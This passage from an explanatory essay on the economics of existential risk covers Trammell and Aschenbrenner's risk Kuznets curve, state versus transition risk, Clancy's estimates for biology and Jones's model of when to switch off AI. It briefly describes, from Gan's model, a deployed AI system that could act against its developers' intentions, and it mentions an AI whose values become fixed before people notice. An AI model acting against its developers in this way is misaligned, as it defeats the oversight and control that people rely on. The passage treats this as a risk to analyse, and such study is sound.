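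Some researchers argue that slower growth would give safety research time to catch up, because safe AI takes longer to develop than unsafe AI or because safety research is harder to divide among many people. In the model, however, slower growth also holds back safety research, and moving scientists from one sector to the other is a different policy from slowing both. This answers only part of the objection. If the decisive event comes within 50 or 100 years, faster growth only raises the simulated hazard over that period, and the later benefits never arrive.

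Population growth does a lot of work in the model too. It never stops, contrary to most forecasts, and it pushes total consumption upwards even when consumption per person is constant. Philip Trammell, who supervised the project, proposed replacing this part with a growth model that does not depend on population, and letting the effect of population on the hazard have an exponent of its own. When he tried a version with a constant population and steadily improving technology, catastrophe was no longer inevitable at high ε, provided γ was not too low. He regarded that result as provisional, since the draft contained errors that he was still checking. (One of them is visible in the formula for the value of survival, where the hazard has the wrong sign.)

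Readers of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noted an objection to the planner from Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk. He thinks that treating safety as a collective choice by the whole world assumes away nearly all of the problem, because rival states take risks that no planner would allow. The draft acknowledges that the world is unlikely to provide the right amount of a global public good, and it presents the planner's path as an ideal that institutions might aim for.

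Critics who worked through the draft in consultation with Trammell concluded that it should move an undecided reader only a little towards its claims about the three regimes, which seems fair. The claim that faster growth improves survival is only slightly more robust. Two more modest claims hold under many different formulas: richer people have more reason to pay for survival, and changing the share of effort that goes to safety can decide whether a civilisation lasts. A temporary period of high danger is also easier to believe in, since it can follow from a few general assumptions, without a detailed forecast of which technologies will arrive when.

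The later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoids several of these objections. Technology improves at a given rate regardless of population, so the results no longer depend on endless population growth. The hazard function includes the technology level itself, and the safety measures include bans. The 2024 version also allows for the possibility that speeding up technology is itself dangerous, one of the few conditions it lists under which acceleration typically raises total risk. The 2025 revision adds technological solutions as a second way for progress to lower risk, alongside the growing willingness to pay for safety. But the exponents in the main hazard function are still constants, and a planner still sets the optimal policy, so the objections about changing technology and rival states also apply to this model (see "When no single planner sets safety spending").

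## When optimal policy makes risk rise and then fall

Many people who worry about extinction believe humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the hazard rate is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2022 that supporters of this idea had mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree, in slides for a January 2025 conference, that the claim is "defended surprisingly little". If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, there needs to be an explanation of why that trend would reverse.

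Their 2024 paper offers an argument based on the wealth effect. Once society is rich enough, the planner may buy so much safety that the hazard falls for ever, even if every new technology is dangerous and the planner cares mainly about the next few decades.

### What the hazard function assumes

The model uses the hazard function from the first section:

C = A·x and δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β.

Consumption C is the technology level A times the share x that society keeps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place three restrictions on the exponents.

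The first is that α is above zero, so better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. This agrees with the pessimist's view of history. Safety's share of the economy has probably risen over the past two centuries, as Aschenbrenner noted, so if the hazard has risen too, technology must have raised it.

The second is that β is above α. Replacing x with C/A in the hazard function gives

δ = δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β.

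If consumption stays fixed while technology improves, the hazard falls only if β exceeds α. The restriction therefore means a society can make itself safer by holding its standard of living constant and putting all its new productive capacity into safety.

The third is that β is above 1, which gives safety effort diminishing returns. (The evidence on the size of β comes in "How fast the returns to safety spending diminish".)

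### When a sacrifice becomes worthwhile

Technology grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does. The planner chooses only x, and today's x affects only today's consumption and today's hazard. So at each date, the planner only has to weigh current consumption against the current hazard.

Suppose society keeps 1 percent more of its feasible consumption. Consumption rises by 1 percent, which adds 1 percent of C·u′(C) to current welfare. With the utility function in these models, C·u′(C) equals C^(1−γ). The hazard meanwhile rises by β percent, and a catastrophe would destroy the expected value of the future,

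v(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−ρ(s−t)) · (S(s)/S(t)) · u(C(s)) ds.

(In an earlier section v stood for the value of a single year of life. Here it is the value of all the years to come, measured in welfare.) The extra danger costs β percent of δ·v. At the best choice of x, the gain from slightly more consumption equals the loss from slightly more danger:

C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v.

If the left side is larger even when society keeps everything, the planner sacrifices nothing.

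Dividing both sides by C^(1−γ) makes the condition easier to use. Let V be the value of the future measured in years of present consumption, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model. A sacrifice is then worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1/(βV).

With the values in the paper's simulation, V is about 210 years of consumption today and β is 2, so the break-even hazard is about 0.24 percent a year. The actual hazard is about 0.11 percent, so a small sacrifice would return less than half its value, and the planner makes none.

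As technology improves, the hazard grows by 2 percent a year in the simulation because nobody is restraining it. Meanwhile, the break-even level falls because richer people have more to lose and miss a unit of consumption less. The hazard reaches the break-even level about 25 years from now, at roughly 0.18 percent.

From then on, the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep the hazard at 1/(βV), so the hazard falls if V keeps rising. This rise and fall is the existential risk Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner found the same shape with four kinds of job, but here it comes from one choice variable.

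### Why survival needs γ above 1

Permanent survival is possible only if the hazard falls faster than 1/t. Once sacrifices have begun, the hazard is

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·v),

and how fast it falls depends on how v grows as people get richer.

When γ is below 1, utility has no ceiling and eventually grows in proportion to C^(1−γ). The value of the future is a sum of utilities, so it grows at the same rate. The numerator and denominator of the fraction therefore grow together, and the hazard settles at a constant. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other values, that constant is 0.5 percent a year, which is higher than today's hazard and gives civilisation a life expectancy of 200 years. The constant does not depend on δ̄, the scale of the danger. If every technology were ten times as dangerous, the planner would accept lower consumption and end up at the same hazard.

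When γ equals 1, the numerator is 1. Consumption grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows by a fixed amount each year, and eventually so does v. The hazard then falls like 1/t, which is slow enough that catastrophe is eventually certain. With the simulation's other values, the hazard is close to 1/t itself, so a society that reaches the year 1000 has about an even chance of reaching the year 2000, and then about the same chance of reaching the year 4000.

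Jones's Russian roulette model has a different result at γ = 1. Research stops at some finite level of consumption, which ends the danger, so people can survive. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the danger comes from existing technologies, and the planner can only keep reducing it.

If γ is above 1, utility cannot exceed 1/(γ−1), so the value of the future, v, cannot exceed 1/(ρ(γ−1)), which is 100 in the simulation. As v approaches that limit, the hazard falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). Consumption grows exponentially, so the hazard shrinks exponentially and its sum over time is finite.

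The rate follows from the same equations. With v constant, combining the optimality condition with δ = δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β makes C^(β+γ−1) proportional to A^(β−α). Consumption therefore grows at (β−α)g/(β+γ−1), and the hazard falls at γ−1 times that:

(β−α)(γ−1)g / (β+γ−1).

With α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and g = 0.02, consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year, although 2 percent is feasible. The hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 173 years. A more patient planner has a lower hazard at every late date, but it falls at the same rate, because that rate does not depend on the discount rate.

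For comparison, the last column below assumes that the hazard is 0.1 percent today and immediately starts declining at its long-run rate.

| γ | Long-run hazard | Time to halve | Chance of permanent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | Never | 0 |
| 1 | Falls like 1/t | Longer each time | 0 |
| 1.1 | Falls 0.1% a year | About 730 years | 35% |
| 1.5 | Falls 0.4% a year | 173 years | 78% |
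| 2 | Falls 0.67% a year | 104 years | 86% |

Survival becomes possible once γ exceeds 1, but at γ = 1.01 the same calculation gives a chance of only about 1 in 23,000. Knowing that γ is above 1 therefore doesn't show that survival is likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, and they say they focus on values above 1 partly because the important results occur there.

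### The simulated path

The simulation uses a discount rate of 2 percent, γ = 1.5, 2 percent technology growth, α = 1 and β = 2. It starts with feasible consumption at twice the level at which life is barely worth living. Year 0 can stand for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 for the present. The hazard peaks around year 100, and the chance of permanent survival from year 75 is about 65 percent.

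The paper plots the path without listing values. Solving its equations gives approximately these:

| Years from now | Share of feasible consumption given up | Consumption, compared with today | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 61% | 2.9 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 88% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 300 | 97% | 14 | 0.05% |

The hazard takes about 130 years to return to its current level. Cumulative risk from today is about 0.43, and more than 90 percent of it comes after the peak because the hazard declines slowly. The chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years is about 14 percent. As in Aschenbrenner's simulation, even an ideal planner accepts this risk for the sake of consumption now.

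In three centuries, society consumes only about a thirtieth of what it could, though that is still 14 times what people consume today. Much of the sacrifice may consist of leaving dangerous production methods unused, which nobody would experience as a loss of income. Still, this is a strange picture of the future, and the 65 percent figure depends on it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose δ̄, α and β to make the present hazard about 0.1 percent, start the decline near year 100 and make the curve easy to see on a graph, so the peak around 2050 should not be read as a forecast. Other values can move the peak a long way. Raising β lowers the break-even hazard, 1/(βV), and once β passes about 4.5, today's hazard is already above that level. The planner would then be making sacrifices now, and the hazard would already be falling.

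### When risk and safety spending rise together

On the simulated path, the hazard rises only while society spends nothing on safety, and it starts falling once spending begins. Real societies have spent on arms control, laboratory safety and disease surveillance for decades, so the model, taken literally, implies that the risk peaked before that spending began. But the risk has arguably risen over those decades.

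Stokey's pollution model has the same sharp turn, for the same mathematical reason. When x is 1, the first small sacrifice reduces the hazard by a finite amount. While society is poor, that reduction isn't worth the cost, so optimal spending is exactly zero.

An appendix to the paper replaces the hazard function with one in which the very first spending is extremely productive:

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β · (1 − (1−x)^ε)/x, with ε between 0.5 and 1.

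This ε is unrelated to the ones in earlier sections. With ε at 0.6 and β at 2, giving up a thousandth of consumption cuts the hazard by 1.7 percent, compared with 0.2 percent under the original formula. Giving up a hundredth cuts it by 7 percent instead of 2 percent, and giving up a tenth cuts it by 33 percent instead of 19 percent. As safety spending approaches zero, the reduction in hazard per additional unit spent grows without limit, so any society with a future worth saving should spend something on safety.

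On the resulting path, safety spending starts early and grows smoothly. The hazard keeps rising for a while, because growing technology adds danger faster than the modest spending removes it, and then falls. When x is close to zero, the new formula is the old one multiplied by ε, so the long-run rate of decline is still 0.4 percent a year and survival still requires γ above 1.

This answers the objection, but only by assuming a suitable curve for the early returns to safety. With a different curve, the planner may make large sacrifices from the outset, or the hazard may fall from the beginning. The theory therefore allows risk to rise alongside spending, but does not predict that it will.

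### Testing the premises

The argument for an eventual decline in risk rests on six premises:

1. Better technology raises the hazard if society keeps the same share of feasible consumption.
2. Better technology also makes it possible to lower the hazard without lowering consumption.
3. Enough effort can bring the hazard as close to zero as anyone likes.
4. Technology keeps improving fast enough.
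5. Utility curvature, γ, is above 1.
6. Society chooses safety as the planner would.

The optimist does not need the first premise, because it makes the conclusion harder to reach. If new technologies reduce the hazard on balance, as better vaccines might, survival is easier. In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep the Kuznets curve but now ask what growth rate minimises total risk (see "Whether faster growth raises or lowers total risk").

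The second premise matters far more. If α and β are both 2, the hazard equals δ̄·C², so it depends only on consumption, however good technology gets. To halve the hazard every 173 years, people would have to consume 0.2 percent less each year. Starting from today's level in the simulation, they would reach the point where life is barely worth living after about 1,100 years, and they would have to keep cutting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this endless shrinking of consumption as the destruction of civilisation by other means. If β is below α, the hazard rises even when consumption is constant.

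A society that can ban technologies has some protection against this case, because it can refuse to use a new one, keep its old standard of living and be no less safe than before. That supports a β at least as large as α, provided that the society can enforce the ban and that the knowledge does no harm by itself. Both conditions may fail for recipes for dangerous pathogens. For β to be strictly larger, new technology must also improve safety.

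The hazard falls slowly when β is only slightly larger than α. With α at 1 and β at 1.2, it eventually falls by 0.12 percent a year. If it started at 0.1 percent a year and fell at that rate from now on, the chance of permanent survival would be 43 percent instead of 78 percent.

There is also very little evidence about how the hazard behaves when x is close to zero and society has already given up nearly everything it can. Long-run survival depends on that behavior, but no society has ever given up that much. Estimates of what safety spending achieves concern the first small sacrifices, when x is close to 1.

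The formula builds in the third premise, since the hazard goes to zero as x does. If spending cannot remove some part of the hazard, the hazard summed over time is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain (see "Risk that spending cannot remove").

The fourth premise holds easily in the simulation, where technology grows exponentially, but slower growth may not be enough. If technology grows as t^k, where t is time, then with the simulation's parameters the hazard falls as 1/t^(k/5), and permanent survival is possible only if k is above 5. If technology advanced by the same absolute amount each year (k = 1), the hazard would keep falling forever, but permanent survival would be impossible.

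Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove a more general version of these results for γ above 1, in which the hazard can be almost any function of technology and the consumption share that meets three conditions. The hazard must go to zero when consumption does. A 1 percent rise in the consumption share must raise it by at least as large a percentage as a 1 percent rise in technology does. And each further cut in the consumption share must reduce the hazard by no more than the one before.

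What happens then depends on whether people would gain more from a little extra consumption or a little extra safety if consumption were held at some high level while technology improved without limit. If they would gain more from consumption at every high level, the planner lets it grow without limit. Each extra unit of consumption then matters less and less, so the planner has less and less reason to tolerate danger, and the hazard falls towards zero. If they would gain more from safety, even stopping the growth of consumption is not enough to make the world safe. Consumption cannot keep growing without limit, and under mild further conditions the hazard does not approach zero.

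For permanent survival, the hazard must also fall fast enough. Since it shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(1−γ), consumption must grow faster than t^(1/(γ−1)). That means faster than t^2 when γ = 1.5 and faster than t^10 when γ = 1.1. Exponential growth is fast enough in both cases. Technology must permit growth this fast, and a planner who weighs consumption against safety along the way must choose it.

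Another formula that passes the test assumes redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption can cause a catastrophe only if several independent protections fail together, so adding protections cuts the risk very quickly. On the optimal path, the hazard eventually falls at a rate of (γ−1)g, which is 1 percent a year at the simulation's values, so it halves every 69 years. The planner still gives up a growing share of feasible consumption, but the share kept shrinks like 1/t rather than exponentially. The general result makes the Kuznets curve less dependent on one convenient equation, but it does not establish whether the real hazard function meets the conditions.

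The evidence for the fifth premise is reasonably good, as the section on wealth and safety explained, but it comes from ordinary choices about money and work. The premise has to hold at consumption levels far above any that people have experienced. If γ dropped to 1 or below among people a hundred times richer than we are today, the hazard would stop falling fast enough.

The sixth premise is the least realistic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. That is roughly 0.00014 percent of world consumption, which is about $72.5 trillion a year. They think this greatly understates the true sacrifice, because it leaves out consumption that regulation prevents and spending that also guards against smaller disasters. But in the variant where the first spending is very productive, the planner would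 already be giving up a little over 1 percent of feasible consumption today. Even if the true sacrifice were a thousand times Ord's figure, it would be only about a tenth of what the planner would give up.

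## Whether faster growth raises or lowers total risk

A society that expects risk to rise and then fall could try to delay the dangerous period or to get through it quickly. The safer choice depends partly on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it.

State risk comes from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons or the knowledge of how to make dangerous viruses, and it lasts as long as society stays at that level of technology. Transition risk comes from developing or deploying something new, as when a frontier virology laboratory runs an experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give these examples in their conference slides.

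AI can pose both state risks and transition risks. In Gan's model, a capable system poses a state risk because every month it is in use gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a transition risk.

### Crossing dangerous levels faster

Suppose first that all risk is state risk, so the hazard depends only on the technology level A. Cumulative risk is the hazard added up over time, but one can also add it up over levels of technology. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, in units per year, society spends 1/Ȧ years on each unit. Hence

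∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where the left side runs from today to infinity and the right side runs from today's technology level to infinity.

The annual hazard at each level of technology is the same however fast technology advances, but faster growth means less time spent at each level. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 percent a year over a range of technology that takes 50 years to cross. The cumulative hazard is then 0.1, and the chance of surviving the crossing is about 90 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the crossing takes 25 years and the chance of surviving it rises to about 95 percent.

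As in Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation, people living through the acceleration could easily conclude that it raises total risk even though it lowers it, because a hazard that is still rising with technology rises faster at first.

If cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain and a temporary acceleration in growth doesn't change that, but a permanent acceleration can make long-run survival possible by making cumulative risk finite. For example, the hazard might start at 0.1 percent a year and halve each time the technology level doubles. If technology gains the same absolute amount every year, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, and catastrophe is still eventually certain. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, the hazard falls by about 2 percent a year, cumulative risk is 0.05, and the chance of permanent survival is about 95 percent.

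These results apply to accelerations that bring every later level of technology forward. A temporary boom raised total risk in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, but in this model it can either raise or lower risk. In the simulation from the previous section, a technology level 10 percent higher for one year raises that year's hazard by 10 percent if society is not yet making sacrifices for safety. Once society is making them, the hazard falls by about 2 percent, because the richer society's extra caution outweighs the extra danger.

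Permanent stagnation is the worst case for state risk, because a constant hazard makes catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a setback that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but society would have to live through the past century's dangers again, including its nuclear standoffs.

### What a ten-year leap is worth

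Under optimal policy, acceleration has two further benefits. Society is richer at later technology levels, so the planner is willing to spend more on safety. A planner who expects faster growth also values the future more, which can justify larger sacrifices before the growth arrives.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through an example in which technology jumps today to the level it would otherwise have reached in ten years. That level is 22 percent higher, and growth then continues at 2 percent a year. The best policy in their model does not depend on history, so society in effect skips the next ten years. The hazard would have been about 0.1 percent at the start of those years and would have risen by 2 percent a year, so they would have added

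0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1)/0.02 = 0.011

to cumulative risk. Removing them multiplies the chance of permanent survival by 1.011, which raises it from about 65 percent by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for such a large jump in technology, since a safety measure that lowered the hazard by 2.6 percent at every future date would achieve as much. The leap also raises the chance of catastrophe over the next ten years from 1.1 to 1.3 percent, and on the simulated path it takes about a century to reduce the total risk counted from today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, but in their state-risk model concern for permanent survival gives no reason to do so.

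They also compare a permanent gain in technology with greater patience and consider the effects similar. In their simulation, the two have similar effects on how much consumption society sacrifices, but much less similar effects on the hazard. Late on the path, doubling the technology level reduces the share of consumption that society keeps by 34 percent, and halving the discount rate reduces it by 24 percent. But better technology also adds to the hazard, so doubling it lowers the hazard by only 13 percent, while halving the discount rate lowers it by 43 percent. Technology would have to rise 16-fold to lower the hazard as much as halving the discount rate does, which would take about 140 years at 2 percent growth.

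Faster growth can shorten civilisation's life if utility curvature, γ, is below 1. Permanent survival is then impossible with or without growth, so growth affects only how long civilisation lasts. If γ is 0.5 and the other parameters keep their values from the simulation, stopping at today's technology gives a life expectancy of about 900 years. Growth eventually cuts that to 200 years, and faster growth does so sooner.

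### When discovery itself is dangerous

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of technological change as well:

δ = δ̄·A^α·Ȧ^ζ·x^β.

A 1 percent rise in speed raises the hazard by about ζ percent. If ζ is zero, this is the old hazard function. If ζ is positive, one can think of each unit of A as a new technology, and ζ determines whether several new technologies are more dangerous arriving together than one after another. The exponent α determines whether later technologies are more dangerous to introduce than earlier ones.

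Doubling the speed of technological progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the years needed to cross a given range of technology. If policy does not change, the total risk of crossing that range is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. Jones's Russian roulette model corresponds to ζ = 1, because the chance that a round is fatal does not depend on how soon the next one follows. Gan likewise assumes that the risk from training stronger AI systems depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast.

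A planner who is already paying for safety would respond to the extra danger by paying more. Suppose ζ is 2, so that doubling the speed would quadruple the hazard. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the planner cuts the consumption share by 43 percent, and the hazard rises by only 32 percent. The crossing takes half as long, so total risk falls by about a third. In general, acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below

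1 + β/(γ − 1),

which is 5 with these values. The table shows how doubling the speed changes the total risk of crossing a short range of technology.

| ζ | Policy does not change | Optimal policy, with mitigation under way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls by 50% | falls by 50% |
| 0.5 | falls by 29% | falls by 46% |
| 1 | no change | falls by 43% |
| 2 | doubles | falls by 34% |

The formula applies to brief accelerations, which barely change the value of the future. A longer acceleration could raise or lower that value, because faster change now brings danger as well as income.

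The higher threshold, which looks very favourable to acceleration, has three weaknesses. The first is that it applies only once the planner has started to make sacrifices. Until then the threshold remains 1, and in the simulation the planner makes no sacrifices for the next 25 years, so under the model's own assumptions the lower threshold applies today.

The argument also depends on an enormous policy response. Few governments would cut consumption by 43 percent in response to technology advancing twice as fast. The response is weaker if γ is higher, because people then feel each further cut more sharply. The threshold falls to 3 at γ = 2 and to about 1.7 at γ = 4. The strong curvature that leads richer societies to buy more safety therefore weakens this argument.

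Finally, in the hazard function, a given sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this assumption fits some safety measures but not others. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs the same whether one laboratory or ten might leak, so running risky experiments at the same time makes protection cheaper. Protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory, so running them at the same time saves nothing. They offer the model as an illustration of what policy can do and think other plausible models would probably give a different result.

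### Slowing down and stopping

With pure transition risk, stopping prevents any further risk, but slowing down may not reduce the total. Suppose ten future experiments each carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6 percent whether society runs them over ten years or a hundred. If it stops for good after the third, the total risk is 3 percent.

Slowing down can even raise total risk, because a society that only slows down still reaches every dangerous technology eventually and takes longer to do so. If ζ is one half, halving the speed lowers the yearly hazard by 29 percent but doubles the number of years at risk, so total risk rises by 41 percent.

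If existing technologies are also dangerous, halting development does not guarantee safety. Gan explains that slowing AI development adds months of state risk (the risk from systems already in use) and leaves transition risk (the risk from moving to new ones) unchanged. A pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues. Transition risk returns when development resumes, unless people have used the time to make the next step safer ("When waiting buys safety").

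The appeal of a permanent halt therefore depends on how dangerous the world already is. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argued that stagnation might be better than continued growth if risk is low now and would peak at a very high level. For example, suppose present technology carries a hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year, and continued growth offers a 65 percent chance of permanent survival. A society that stopped growing would be more likely to still exist for about the first 43,000 years. It would still be doomed eventually, but many people would prefer those odds. If today's hazard were 0.1 percent a year, the society that stopped would keep that advantage for only a few centuries.

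### The growth rate that minimises risk

In the December 2025 revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." Below that rate, faster growth raises both consumption and the chance of survival. They contrast this with earlier work that treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which would be true only if no existing technology were dangerous.

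According to passages from the revision that appear in 2PM's *Strategy*, a commentary on a business blog, the risk-minimising rate is above zero if there is any state risk, and it can be finite if transition risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experimentation (ζ above 1).

Suppose that at 2 percent growth, state risk and transition risk are each 0.1 percent a year. Annual state risk is the same at any growth rate, but doubling the growth rate quadruples annual transition risk (ζ = 2). The table shows the total risk over the time it takes society's technology level to double.

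| Growth per year | Years to double | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.087 |
| 2% | 35 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| 4% | 17 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.087 |

Growth of 2 percent is safest here because the two risks are equal at that rate. If state risk were four times as large, the safest rate would be 4 percent. If transition risk were a hundred times as large as state risk at 2 percent growth, the safest rate would be 0.2 percent.

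The risk-minimising rate of progress can be positive and still be far below the present rate. The result counts against stopping permanently, but it leaves open whether the world should speed up or slow down. Someone who thinks that nearly all the danger comes from building new AI systems, and that building them quickly is disproportionately dangerous, can accept the theorem and still favour much slower progress. Nobody has measured ζ or the split between the two kinds of risk.

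### When safety does not keep pace

Even with pure state risk, acceleration is safe only if it brings forward everything that affects the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed schedule:

δ = A·x, with x = (1 + t)^−2.

Here x stands for policies and tools that improve over time, regardless of how fast other technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, with t in centuries, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. With no technological progress (k = 0), the chance of permanent survival is 37 percent. At k = 0.5 it is 14 percent, and at k = 0.9 it is about 1 in 22,000. When k is 1 or more, catastrophe is certain.

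Under the same assumption, the ten-year leap in technology lowers the probability of permanent survival from 65 percent to 59 percent. Society keeps to its old timetable for safety, giving up the same share of feasible consumption at each date as it would have without the leap, so the hazard is 22 percent higher at every date. The loss of 6 percentage points is about eight times the gain from the leap under optimal policy.

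For the leap to leave survival unchanged, safety policy would have to shift nearly nine years earlier, with sacrifices beginning in about 16 years instead of 25. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology can lower total risk only if policy fails severely and for a long time. In their simulation, however, the failure need not be severe, because the leap's benefit disappears if safety policy permanently lags technology by just over a year more than it otherwise would have.

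Governments may well fall further behind than that, because no single planner sets safety policy for the world (see "When no single planner sets safety spending"). Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that risk may not decline if countries fail to coordinate, or if an AI's values become fixed before people recognise the danger. In the second case, the wealth meant to pay for safety comes too late.

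Acceleration is also harmful if it mainly speeds up dangerous technologies. Supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens could lower risk by more than any change in the overall pace. It is unclear how far anyone can separate useful technologies from dangerous ones. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could now be very valuable if transformative AI is near.

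### An estimate for biology

Clancy examines a practical version of the question, in which a philanthropist can pay to make scientific institutions work better, for instance by funding trials of different ways to award research grants. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it also brings forward the day when terrorists could design viruses deadlier than any found in nature, at which point the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe jumps. If the best defences come from AI companies that work mostly outside academic science, the philanthropist's funding may speed up the development of these weapons but not of the defences against them.

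Clancy measures the benefits of science by estimating its long-run effects on income and health and converting both into welfare. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no risk of civilisation ending, these benefits outweigh the harm unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15 percent of people each year, or around 12 million at the present world population.

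For the risks, he uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated 59 questions and revised their forecasts. Half were superforecasters, who have a strong record in short-term forecasting contests, and half were experts on the subjects. One question asked for the probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.25 percent by 2030 and 4 percent by 2100, while the experts gave 1.22 and 10.25 percent. Superforecasters thought a non-engineered pathogen was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill that many people by 2030, but slightly less likely by 2100, which fits the idea of a coming period of biological danger.

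The tournament's forecasts of ordinary mortality are well below Clancy's break-even point, so on that basis science should go faster. Once extinction is included, the answer depends on whose forecasts are used and how much the long-run future is worth. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. With the experts' figures, one version of the model implies that science should not be accelerated if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If that threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, it is roughly 14,000 years with the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, though he thinks there is little evidence for any estimate of the long-run future's value.

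At a 2 percent discount rate, an endless future at today's level of welfare is worth as much as 50 undiscounted years of it. A planner using that rate would accelerate science even if the experts' forecasts were right. At 0.1 percent, the same future is worth 1,000 years, and the experts' forecasts would be a reason not to accelerate. A planner who gives more weight to the distant future therefore has more reason for caution here, but more reason for speed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state-risk model.

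The disagreement comes from how faster growth affects the end of the dangerous period. In their model, faster growth makes the period both start and end sooner. In Clancy's main calculation, faster science only makes it start sooner. He separately considers the possibility that science eventually reduces the danger, in which case faster science could shorten the period. If the hazard during the period is 0.1 percent a year, starting it a year earlier without changing the end date adds 0.1 percentage points to cumulative risk. If the period also ended two years earlier, cumulative risk would instead fall by 0.1 percentage points.

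## How much extinction risk to accept for AI-driven growth

Clancy weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered viruses. With AI, both the benefits and the danger are larger, since it might speed up growth several times over and might also kill everyone. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of his 2023 working paper, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for such growth. His answers range from zero to more than 90 percent, depending on the assumptions.

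### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simple model, consumption grows at rate g for as long as society runs the AI, and each year of running it carries a probability δ of extinction. Society chooses only the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If people survive, they consume c = c₀e^(gT) for ever, with no further growth. The planner therefore maximises

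e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI puts u(c) at risk with probability δ, so it costs δ·u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g·c·u′(c). (Population and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so neither affects the decision.) Setting the cost equal to the benefit and dividing by c·u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = g/δ.

Here v is again the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. Society should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach g/δ and then switch it off for good.

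Jones supposes that the AI brings 10 percent yearly growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of human extinction, so g/δ is 10. For the average American, v is about 6 today. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to rise by 4 and reach 10. That takes 40 years at 10 percent a year, so the planner accepts 40 years of the yearly risk, which amounts to a one-in-three chance of extinction.

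The table shows how quickly this willingness to accept risk disappears as γ rises. The row for γ = 1.5 is calculated from Jones's formula, and the other rows are his own figures.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Doubling the risk from 1 to 2 percent therefore reduces the recommended time running the AI from 40 years to zero, and both risk figures are assumed, not estimated.

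Under logarithmic utility, the planner can also, oddly, accept more total extinction risk when AI is safer. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the planner runs the AI for 940 years and accepts a 61 percent chance of extinction, almost twice the chance accepted at a hazard of 1 percent a year. With γ at 2 and the same 0.1 percent hazard, the planner stops after 27 years and accepts a less than 3 percent chance of extinction.

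People with different incomes would disagree about when to stop the AI. If γ is 2 and the hazard is 2 percent, the average American would never want to run it, but someone who consumes half as much would run it for about five years, because they value a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption.

### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

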